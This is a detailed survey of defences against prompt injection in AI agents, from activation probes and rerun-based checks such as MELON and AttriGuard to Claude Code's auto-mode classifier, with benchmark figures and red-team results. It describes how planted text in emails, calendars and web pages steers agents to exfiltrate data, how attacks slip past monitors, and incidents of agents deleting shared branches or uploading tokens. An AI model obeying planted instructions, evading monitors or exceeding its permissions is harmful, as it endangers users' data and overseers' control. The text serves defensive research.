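The first four percentage columns use the default threshold of 0.5. The last column uses a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. It also counts only attacks that the agent fell for.

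In familiar applications, false alarms fall mainly because of the data. Adding twins to the negatives stops a step's position from predicting its label, and adding look-alikes stops its formatting from doing so. With the new method, adding twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of harmless steps from other points in the runs cut them only to 45%, so matching the position matters more than adding harmless data. Adding look-alikes alone fixed most of the formatting problem but left 37% of twins flagged.

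The share of successful attacks caught rose from 79% to 95%, mostly because of the new training method, which reached 91% on the standard data. Matched examples account for only the last four points.

The benefit of training a probe on matched data depends on the threshold a company uses. If 1% of tool outputs contain attacks, a standard probe at the default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to a slower second check, compared with about 74,000 for a probe trained on matched data. At the stricter threshold, both would send about 20,000, because it is high enough to exclude most clean twins.

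#### New applications

To simulate a new product, Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two of AgentDojo's four environments and tested them on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but scores for real attacks fell too. At the default threshold, the matched probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probes caught 95%.

The medians for successful attacks were 82% and 80%, but results varied widely between models. Matched training raised the share caught from 35% to 69% on Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it from 97% to 81% on gpt-oss-20b. If a company instead set the threshold on the new application's own normal traffic, standard probes would catch more successful attacks (87%) than matched probes (74%). Training on a third environment hardly helped. In four of the six models, the agent fell for far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones, so the misses are less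 serious than they look.

Matched training also removes only the shortcuts it covers. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the matched probes still flagged 49% of the notices in familiar applications.

The researchers also used the same matched data to train a simple classifier that doesn't need hidden states, only word counts from the latest tool output. In familiar applications, it caught every successful attack and flagged fewer twins and look-alikes than the probe. However, AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per environment, and either detector may have learned to spot that account. In new applications, with the threshold from training, the word-count classifier caught only 38% of successful attacks, compared with the probe's 82%. The case for a probe is therefore strongest where a company has to use an existing threshold on a product it has not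 yet tested.

### Presence and compliance

Kale and Vishwanath's labels, like Dong and colleagues', mark whether the agent has read an injection. A company may care more about whether the agent is about to follow it. TaskTracker gave similar scores to injections the model followed and those it ignored. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this an advantage because any instruction from outside text crosses a boundary, and the detector doesn't have to predict whether the attack will work.

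Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an October study from the security company Operant AI, scored successful and failed attacks separately. They adapted five methods to the same prompts and ran them on two open models, with 2,000 attacks each. Besides Attention Tracker and Dong and colleagues' probe, they used:

- PIShield, a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones
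- J-lens, which translates activations into words and so can reveal attack-related concepts
- a version of Ye and colleagues' role probes that measures how closely outside text resembles a system message inside the model

Each figure below is an AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
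|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections leave a stronger trace of recognition than subtle ones and are easier for the model to reject. J-lens's scores barely distinguished successful attacks on Gemma from harmless prompts. The other three methods did better on successful attacks, perhaps because they measure how much the outside text shapes the reply.

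The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma and all follow one recipe, so a detector could partly be responding to the recipe's wording. But they make up only 53 of 800 on Qwen, where the methods split into the same stronger and weaker groups. A larger concern is that the prompts were single exchanges with the outside text clearly marked. Attention Tracker scored near random on AgentDojo, so its lead may not hold in an agent's long tool outputs.

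#### Separate probes for each question

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. Both probes used the model's division of attention between instructions and data, but their weights were nearly unrelated. On Qwen3-8B, the detection probe typically used about 10 attention heads and the prediction probe 100–300. The system rejects an input only if both probes flag it.

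In a sentiment-classification task with the weakest instructions, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. Detectors that look for the presence of an injection rejected between 89% and 100% of those 322 inputs, even though the model would have handled them correctly. The two-probe system rejected only 12.4% of them, but it let through successful attacks equal to 1.6% of the 500. This trade-off is less attractive for an agent, which might still follow the planted text at a later step even if the system's prediction for the current step was right.

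Interventions inside the model also suggest that the presence of an attack is separate from the model's compliance with it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took runs in which a model obeyed an attack and replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect the attack from the first layer onwards, but replacements in the first half of the network rarely changed the outcome. Replacing the state at layer 24 of 36 made the model resist in 92% of cases. The effect was weaker in reasoning models, and no single replacement controlled the outcome of an agent's longer run. A probe that predicts compliance from one moment may therefore work less well for agents than for chatbots.

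#### Using a presence signal to change behaviour

Knowing only that an injection is present can still help. Dong and colleagues describe a "knowledge–action gap", in which the model follows an injection even though its hidden state contains a clear sign of the attack. They examined 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, the model's written reasoning identified the risk in 47% of these steps, but the model took no defensive action. In another 31%, the reasoning did not discuss the risk.

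When the probe's score passes 0.5, Dong and colleagues' software begins the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, on that turn and the next three. On difficult AgentDojo attacks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The smaller model completed slightly more harmless tasks (69.1%, up from 65.6%), and the larger one slightly fewer (89.7%, down from 92.4%). Adding the passage at every turn was about as safe but lowered harmless-task completion to 54.3% for the smaller model and 82.4% for the larger. As with a warning attached to a tool output, a false alarm does little harm, so even a probe that flags many clean twins may be accurate enough.

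### Who can run a probe

A probe needs the model's activations, so a company can run one only if it has the weights and hosts the model itself. For a closed model, the developer has to run the probe, as Anthropic does on tool outputs in many of its products. Wen and colleagues found that an attacker with knowledge of a probe can lower its detection rate by optimising an attack against it.

Dong and colleagues suggest a way to monitor a closed model from outside. They ran Qwen3-8B on transcripts of other agents' runs and applied its probe to the resulting activations. The probe detected injections about as well as the probes built for the original models. This method requires running a second model over the whole context, which loses much of the saving in computation. It also measures only Qwen3-8B's response to the text, so it gives weaker evidence of whether the agent will follow an injection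 than of whether one is present.

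## Checking whether an action serves the user's request

Text classifiers and probes look for signs of an attack in what the agent has read. Another kind of detector checks whether the user would want the action the agent proposes. For example, an emailed request for payment may contain nothing that a classifier would recognise as hostile, but this check can still flag the payment if the user only asked for a summary of their email.

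*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking "Does this serve the intended tasks?" instead of "Is this harmful?" In one example, a user asks how to prepare a single dish on a menu, and a line in the menu's footer tells assistants to give instructions and costs for every dish. The line isn't obviously malicious, so a filter for hostile text might pass it, but an agent that obeyed it would be doing something the user hadn't requested.

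The check can run at the hook before a tool call, in time to stop the action. Working out what the user would want is the hard part, because people rarely list every step of a task. Some defences ask a language model to judge whether the action serves the request. Others rerun the agent's step with part of the context changed, to find out what caused the action.

### Asking a model to judge each step

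Jia and colleagues' defence, Task Shield, uses a language model to compare everything that happens in a run with the user's request:

1. It extracts a list of tasks, t_1, t_2 and so on, from the user's messages.
2. It extracts every instruction from later messages, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and any directions in a tool output.
3. It scores each instruction e from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each task, and adds the scores: C(e) = Σ_j c(e, t_j).
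4. If C(e) is 0, it treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and tells the agent why. If the instruction is in a tool output, it passes the output on with a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks.

An action can score highly even if it helps only indirectly, such as checking which rooms are free when the user wants to book a meeting room. If the user asks for a summary of their email, transferring money contributes nothing to that task, so Task Shield should block the transfer.

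On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks than it did without Task Shield. Jia and colleagues don't report the added time or expense, but say that the cost of model queries limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

The rule in step 4 is lenient because any score above zero is enough. The judge also considers the conversation, including tool outputs, so an attacker can try to supply a reason for the action. He et al. raise this objection to plausibility checks in general, noting that planted text can make a payment look like a prerequisite for finishing the user's task.

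Meta's AlignmentCheck also relies on this kind of judgement. It was released in April 2025 as part of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of safeguards for agents. According to The Hacker News' *meta launches llamafirewall framework* (2025), it inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent's goal. In Meta's own AgentDojo results, reported in The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9% but used somewhat more compute than Prompt Guard 2, Meta's text classifier. Using both cut the rate to 1.75%, but task completion dropped to 42.7%.

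Reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a hijacked model can invent a justification for what it is about to do, as He and colleagues point out. A judge that reads the reasoning would read the justification too. (Claude Code's auto mode also has a model judge actions before they run.)

### Hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests what caused an action, not whether it seems plausible. When an attack succeeds, the agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's task. So if the model proposes the same tool call without knowing the task, the call probably came from something it read.

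At step t, MELON does the following:

1. It lets the agent draw its action as usual, A_t ~ π(· | H_t), but holds any tool calls.
2. It builds a masked context. This leaves out T and the agent's past actions, joins the tool outputs O_1, …, O_{t−1} into one block, and adds a neutral task T_0. The neutral task is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It runs the same model on the masked context, A_t^mask ~ π(· | T_0, O_1, …, O_{t−1}), and adds any proposed tool calls to a cache. It never executes these calls.
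4. It converts the calls in A_t and in the cache to vectors that represent their meaning. If any call in A_t has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a cached call, it stops the agent.

Suppose T is a request to summarise unread email. The agent's first action, A_1, fetches five messages, and one of them asks for a transfer of money. Three things can happen at step 2:

- The agent proposes the transfer. The masked run, which has orders to follow instructions in the emails, proposes it too. The calls match, and MELON stops the agent before any money moves.
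- The agent ignores the planted text and writes the summary. The masked run still proposes a transfer, but A_2 contains no call to match it, so the user gets the summary.
- There was no attack after all. The masked run summarises the emails and proposes no calls.

The cache is needed because the two runs may act at different times. If the user's task is long, the original run might finish it before starting the attacker's, while the masked run has only the attacker's task and makes the transfer at once. Comparing only tool calls matters even more. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the model's written replies, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the two runs worded their replies differently.

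### Weakening the instructions in tool output

AttriGuard, He and colleagues' defence, keeps the user's request and changes the tool output. Its aim is to estimate how much a proposed call c owes to instructions in what the agent read. They define this "control effect" as

CE_t(c) = log p_t(c) − log p_t⁰(c)

where p_t(c) is the probability that the model proposes c in its real context, and p_t⁰(c) is the probability if the tool outputs kept their facts but lost any extra power to steer the agent. A large difference suggests that outside text is driving the call. Commercial models don't usually expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears in a second run:

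1. The agent proposes A_t from H_t. If A_t contains no tool call, AttriGuard lets the answer through.
2. Another model rewrites the newest tool output, O_{t−1}, as Õ_{t−1}. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into third-person statements. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it.
3. AttriGuard builds a shadow context, H̃_t = (T, A_1, Õ_1, …, A_{t−1}, Õ_{t−1}), and runs the agent's model on it to get Ã_t.
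4. A call in A_t can run if Ã_t contains the same call. If the tool matches but its arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call is consistent with T.
5. If the call fails this test, AttriGuard blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning. The agent can then carry on with the user's task.

The shadow context repeats the agent's real past actions. Otherwise, small differences in planning would accumulate over the run, and harmless calls would stop matching.

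In the email example, H̃_2 still contains the request for a summary, but the planted command has become a remark that one email mentions a payment. No instruction to pay remains, so the model writes the summary, and AttriGuard blocks the transfer. If the user had asked the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rewriting would keep the amount and account number. T would contain the instruction to pay, so the transfer should appear in both runs.

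In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, He and colleagues tried giving the agent the rewritten text directly. This also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under AttriGuard. Rewriting loses details that tool calls need, which matters less in a run used only as a check.

#### Continuing after an attack

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of rerun. After each tool output, it can replace the user's request with a probe, which is a prompt for the model to identify any passages in the output meant to direct the agent and the action they would lead to. It deletes those passages, then repeats both the original step and the probe on the cleaned text, without executing anything.

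AgentSentry raises an alarm if both the agent's proposed action and the action found by the probe disappear after the deletion while the user's request stays the same. It also looks for a gradual shift of control across the last three tool outputs, and for actions that match an instruction the probe found earlier.

In one test, a user asked for help scheduling a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's email, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. The probe detected this instruction after the first tool output, but AgentSentry did not intervene because the agent was still working on the lunch. Two outputs later, the agent tried to open the mailbox. AgentSentry withheld the call and had the agent continue from the cleaned text, and it booked the lunch.

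In 560 attacked office tasks with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92.3% of user tasks when the run continued after an alarm, compared with 55.4% when AgentSentry ended it. No attack succeeded in either case.

### How well the methods work on AgentDojo

The table gives each team's results for its own method.

| Method | Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, defended |
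|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 2.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% | 2.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| | o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
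| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 0.0% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 80.4% |

The methods can't be ranked from these figures because Task Shield's are for a single strong attack, while the others are averages over three or four attacks of varying strength. This is also why the figure for undefended GPT-4o ranges from 16% to 48%. AttriGuard also reached 0% or close to it on the two other models He and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

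Zhang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same three models against the same attacks, with 949 attacked cases and 97 harmless tasks per model. The ranges below show how results varied across the three models.

| Method | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2–38.9% | 40.2–57.7% | 0% |
| Task Shield | 4.9–6.7% | 36.7–53.1% | 10.3–22.7% |
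| MELON | 1.0–1.9% | 27.8–41.1% | 14.4–23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% | 20.6–25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 71.7–82.5% | 2.1–5.2% |

Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so AgentSentry's lead may be smaller than it looks. But the older methods stopped most attacks even when other people ran them. Their false alarms are more worrying. AttriGuard interfered with at least a fifth of harmless tasks, though the interference often did little damage because AttriGuard blocks one call and lets the agent continue. With GPT-4o, the agent still completed 73.2% of harmless tasks, down from 78.4%.

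All the rerun methods add substantial computation or delay. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the two runs can happen in parallel. In measurements by He and colleagues on attacked tasks, AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama. AgentSentry increased the time for harmless tasks from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Most tasks contain no attack, so nearly all of this extra time and computation would go to runs that needed no protection.

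### Attacks that need no tool call

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed only words, such as an answer that persuades the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares tool calls, and these goals didn't require any. In ten others, the agent already had information that the masked run tried to fetch again, so the calls didn't match. The remaining eight involved invented information or tools.

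AttriGuard likewise lets through any answer that contains no tool call, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that work through text alone. This is a serious gap for a product that displays its answers in a browser. In EchoLeak, Copilot put the stolen data in an image address inside its answer, and the browser sent it to the attacker. Neither method would have checked that answer. Task Shield checks the agent's written messages, but Jia and colleagues did not test it on an attack like EchoLeak.

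### Tasks that take instructions from a document

When a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in the list. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and all nine asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks because nobody has verified the instructions. They may be right, but the agent still doesn't complete the task the user requested.

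Task Shield does the opposite and counts items on the list as contributing to the user's request, so an item an attacker added would presumably count too. In their AgentDojo tests, He and colleagues removed such cases, along with attacks that work through text alone. The two exclusions covered four user tasks and 62 attacked cases. Four tasks are too few to explain the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues found with AttriGuard. They suggest that changing the tool output also changes harmless actions that properly depend on it.

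Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan in response to what it finds. Their benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub (a site for sharing code) and daily life, and 560 cases in which the agent is attacked. Each task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

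Li and colleagues tested ten defences, and most of them either let many attacks through or made the agent much less useful. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of harmless tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading any outside text, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. DRIFT also starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. With DRIFT, the agent completed 30.0% of harmless tasks, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, had the best balance, completing 55.0% of harmless tasks while 9.0% of attacks succeeded. On the AgentDojo benchmark, its attack success rate was 1.9%.

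The ten defenses tested on AgentDyn did not include Task Shield, AlignmentCheck, MELON, AttriGuard or AgentSentry, so their performance on it can only be inferred. MELON would probably do badly, because its masked run is instructed to follow any instructions it finds, including helpful ones. A legitimate login could therefore match across the masked and normal runs and end the task. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In 12 tasks, the request leaves open the action itself, so the agent legitimately relies on outside text to decide what to do. Another 30 leave open only details such as an amount or a recipient, and 18 are fully specified.

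AttriGuard is more likely to handle a login page correctly, because the user's wish to buy something still gives the model a reason to log in after the rewriting. Long tasks could be a problem, because every harmless call has to survive the second run. He et al. saw harmless-task completion fall by roughly 20% with Llama on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which need up to 18 calls. Task Shield seems well suited to helpful instructions because it credits intermediate steps, but an attacker can present a malicious step as one.

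AgentDyn is small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are weak against the latest models, so it is better evidence about lost usefulness than about security.

### Harm spread over several steps

Checking one action at a time can miss an attack whose individual steps look reasonable. Zhang and colleagues built 96 longer attacks, in which the planted text took effect after a delay, persisted in memory or came from several sources. Of these, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, 32 against MELON and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON stopped attacks only by blocking the email that the user had asked the agent to send, so the agent completed none of the users' tasks.

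In half of these attacks, the agent sent the requested email to the right person but first collected private material that didn't belong in it. The final call looked legitimate, and the evidence was in the earlier reads. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. Without the part of AgentSentry that tracks changes over several tool outputs, 43 succeeded.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compares monitors on about 6,200 synthetic agent runs. Some runs contain injections. In others, the user is the attacker and splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The monitors were general-purpose language models with different instructions, and did not include the five methods above.

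Their results for injections support judging the agent's actions rather than the intent of its tasks. A monitor that read the whole run and judged the intent of the tasks in it had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the same model read the same text but judged the agent's latest action, the AUROC was 0.985. However, the "harmless" runs also contained injections, which the agent had refused to follow, so a monitor that correctly noticed planted text would flag them too. The result therefore shows that judging actions separates obeyed injections from ignored ones, but not that the first monitor failed to notice attacks.

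Pramod and colleagues also measured whether a monitor's first flag came at a useful time. They counted a flag as timely if it fell between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completed the attacker's goal. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless runs, the results for the action monitor were:

| Type of attack | Harmful runs flagged at any time | Harmful runs with a timely first flag |
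|---|---|---|
| Injection | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Harmful request split into parts | 94.3% | 43.3% |

(The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.)

The best monitor for split requests reached 49.5% on the stricter measure. Most of the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early flags are safer than late ones, but an agent that stopped whenever a step might later contribute to harm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. On most of the models tested, action monitors also flagged 28–48% of runs in which the agent refused at the point where the harmful run first went wrong.

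Comparing each step with the user's request would not solve the split-request problem, because every step does serve it. Even for injections, the near-perfect figures come from runs that a single model completed, generating the tool outputs after the attack as well. A 10% false-positive rate would also be far too high for most products.

### Actions that serve both user and attacker

The hardest actions to judge are those the attacker wants and the user might plausibly want too. When He and colleagues let an attacker revise injections against AttriGuard, all the successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. The planted text no longer needed to command the visit. It could just mention that the site had more information, and the agent would go there as a sensible step in the user's task. The visit passed AttriGuard's second run because the user's request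 seemed to justify it.

He and colleagues regard this as a limit of the method, not a wrong attribution, because the request left room for the action. But opening a page can do harm. In ShadowLeak, the agent leaked stolen data by requesting a web address that contained it. If the user would have approved of looking something up but has no opinion about the site, checking the user's intent can't settle whether the visit is safe. A fixed rule about which sites the agent may contact doesn't depend on judging the user's intent.

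## A deployed two-layer system: Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a probe to scan incoming tool outputs and a second language model to decide whether risky actions may run. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

The second model takes the place of the user, who in manual mode must approve file changes and most commands. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. Users who tired of the requests could confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or turn off the checks.

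Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the action classifier to the first two because its internal incident log had real examples of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Blocking a harmful action helps regardless of its cause, but most of the early test results are about accidents.

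### Following a tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to upgrade a library in a project, and the agent proposes a shell command that downloads the upgrade guide from the web. In the design Anthropic described in March, five things happen:

1. Claude Code compares the call with its permission rules. File reads and searches run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any that are too broad, such as one that allows every Python program. No rule covers this download, so it goes to the classifier.
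2. The classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, outputs a single token that means either block or allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass at this point, but suppose it flags this one.
3. The same model considers the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. It concludes that the download serves the user's request and allows it. Only the final instruction differs from step 2, so the system can reuse most of the earlier computation.
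4. The command runs.
5. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans the downloaded text before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the software adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

Suppose the guide contains planted text, and despite the warning the agent proposes to send the project's stored passwords to an outside address. This call also goes to the classifier, which should block it. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually adds one retry instead of ending the task.

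In March, the classifier's prompt contained more than twenty blocking rules, covering actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and running code from unknown sources. By default, the classifier trusted only the repository the user was working in, and companies could describe their other trusted systems in ordinary English. According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, a user can lift some blocks by asking for the specific action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Other rules, such as the one against sending secrets to an outside party, hold even if the user asks for the action, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

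An agent can also hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so whatever they ask for would look authorised. To prevent this, the classifier compares the task with the user's messages at the handover, while those messages are still available. It checks the subagent's actions as they occur and reviews the full history at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. The final review can only attach a warning to the results.

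### What the classifier does not see

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removed the tool outputs and everything the agent had written in its own words. This kept out the planted text that could sway Task Shield's judge and the invented justifications that could sway AlignmentCheck. The classifier would not receive the upgrade guide's request for the passwords, but it wouldn't need it to detect the attack, because sending them to an unknown address does not fit what the user asked for.

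Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

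Because the classifier doesn't see tool output, it can't check where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list from one it made up. The same limitation should affect a user who asks the agent to work through a to-do list in a file. The classifier can't check whether an action is on the list, and Anthropic's rules treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. Auto mode is therefore probably stricter than Task Shield here. It would block some legitimate items, but an attacker who added a dangerous item to the list would gain less.

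Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts without showing it whole tool outputs. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can also receive information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a company's hook can add a note about a particular result, and the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. That file influences both the agent and the classifier, so users have good reason to check it in any repository that someone else wrote.

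The agent still reads the planted text, so auto mode also needs the probe. To succeed, an injection has to avoid detection by the probe or get the agent to ignore the warning, and the resulting action must then look acceptable to a model that never saw the injection. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either one. This is plausible, but its March article gives no detection rate for the probe and no success rate for injections against the two layers together.

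### The first results

The March tests used three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work by Anthropic's employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic exfiltrations missed |
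|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage checks only calls that the fast stage has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch an attack that the fast stage missed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltrations that the fast stage had caught.

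If errors are independent, the fast stage alone would wrongly block at least one call in 83% of harmless tasks with twenty calls. Adding the reasoning stage would lower that to about 8%, and the agent can usually continue.

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is for overeager actions, not injections. It corresponds to only nine of 52 cases, so the 95% interval is roughly 9–30%. The 6.6% figure does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

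In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The exfiltration test is closer to what an attacker would want, but it also measured only whether the action was caught. The agent did not have to read an injection and follow it first. The share of injections that would succeed could therefore be lower than the 5.7% miss rate, since the agent might ignore many of them.

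### Automated and human approval

Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), published on August 7, presents evidence that few users review every action carefully. By then, users were approving 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

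To compare auto mode with human reviewers, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.)

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so asking them to review its approvals would have blocked very few more.

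This is strong evidence that frequent requests make people poor reviewers. The experiment may exaggerate the gap, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code or data of their own to lose. A swapped-in command is also unrelated to the work so far, so a classifier may reject it more easily than an overeager step in a real task. The experiment did not measure how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each refused.

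Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference could be due to the kind of work they were doing.

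Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection, which is the greater worry. The tester study provides little evidence about injection, since nobody planted text for an agent to read.

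### Tests by outside companies

Two companies ran attacks for Anthropic before the August announcement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data.

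Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes examples that Anthropic had used to make its changes, so the improvement on unseen attacks is more informative. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not predict the miss rate in normal use.

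Trajectory Labs tested complete injections, in which an agent had to read planted text and then carry out the attacker's goal. It prepared 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

#### What 72 scenarios can establish

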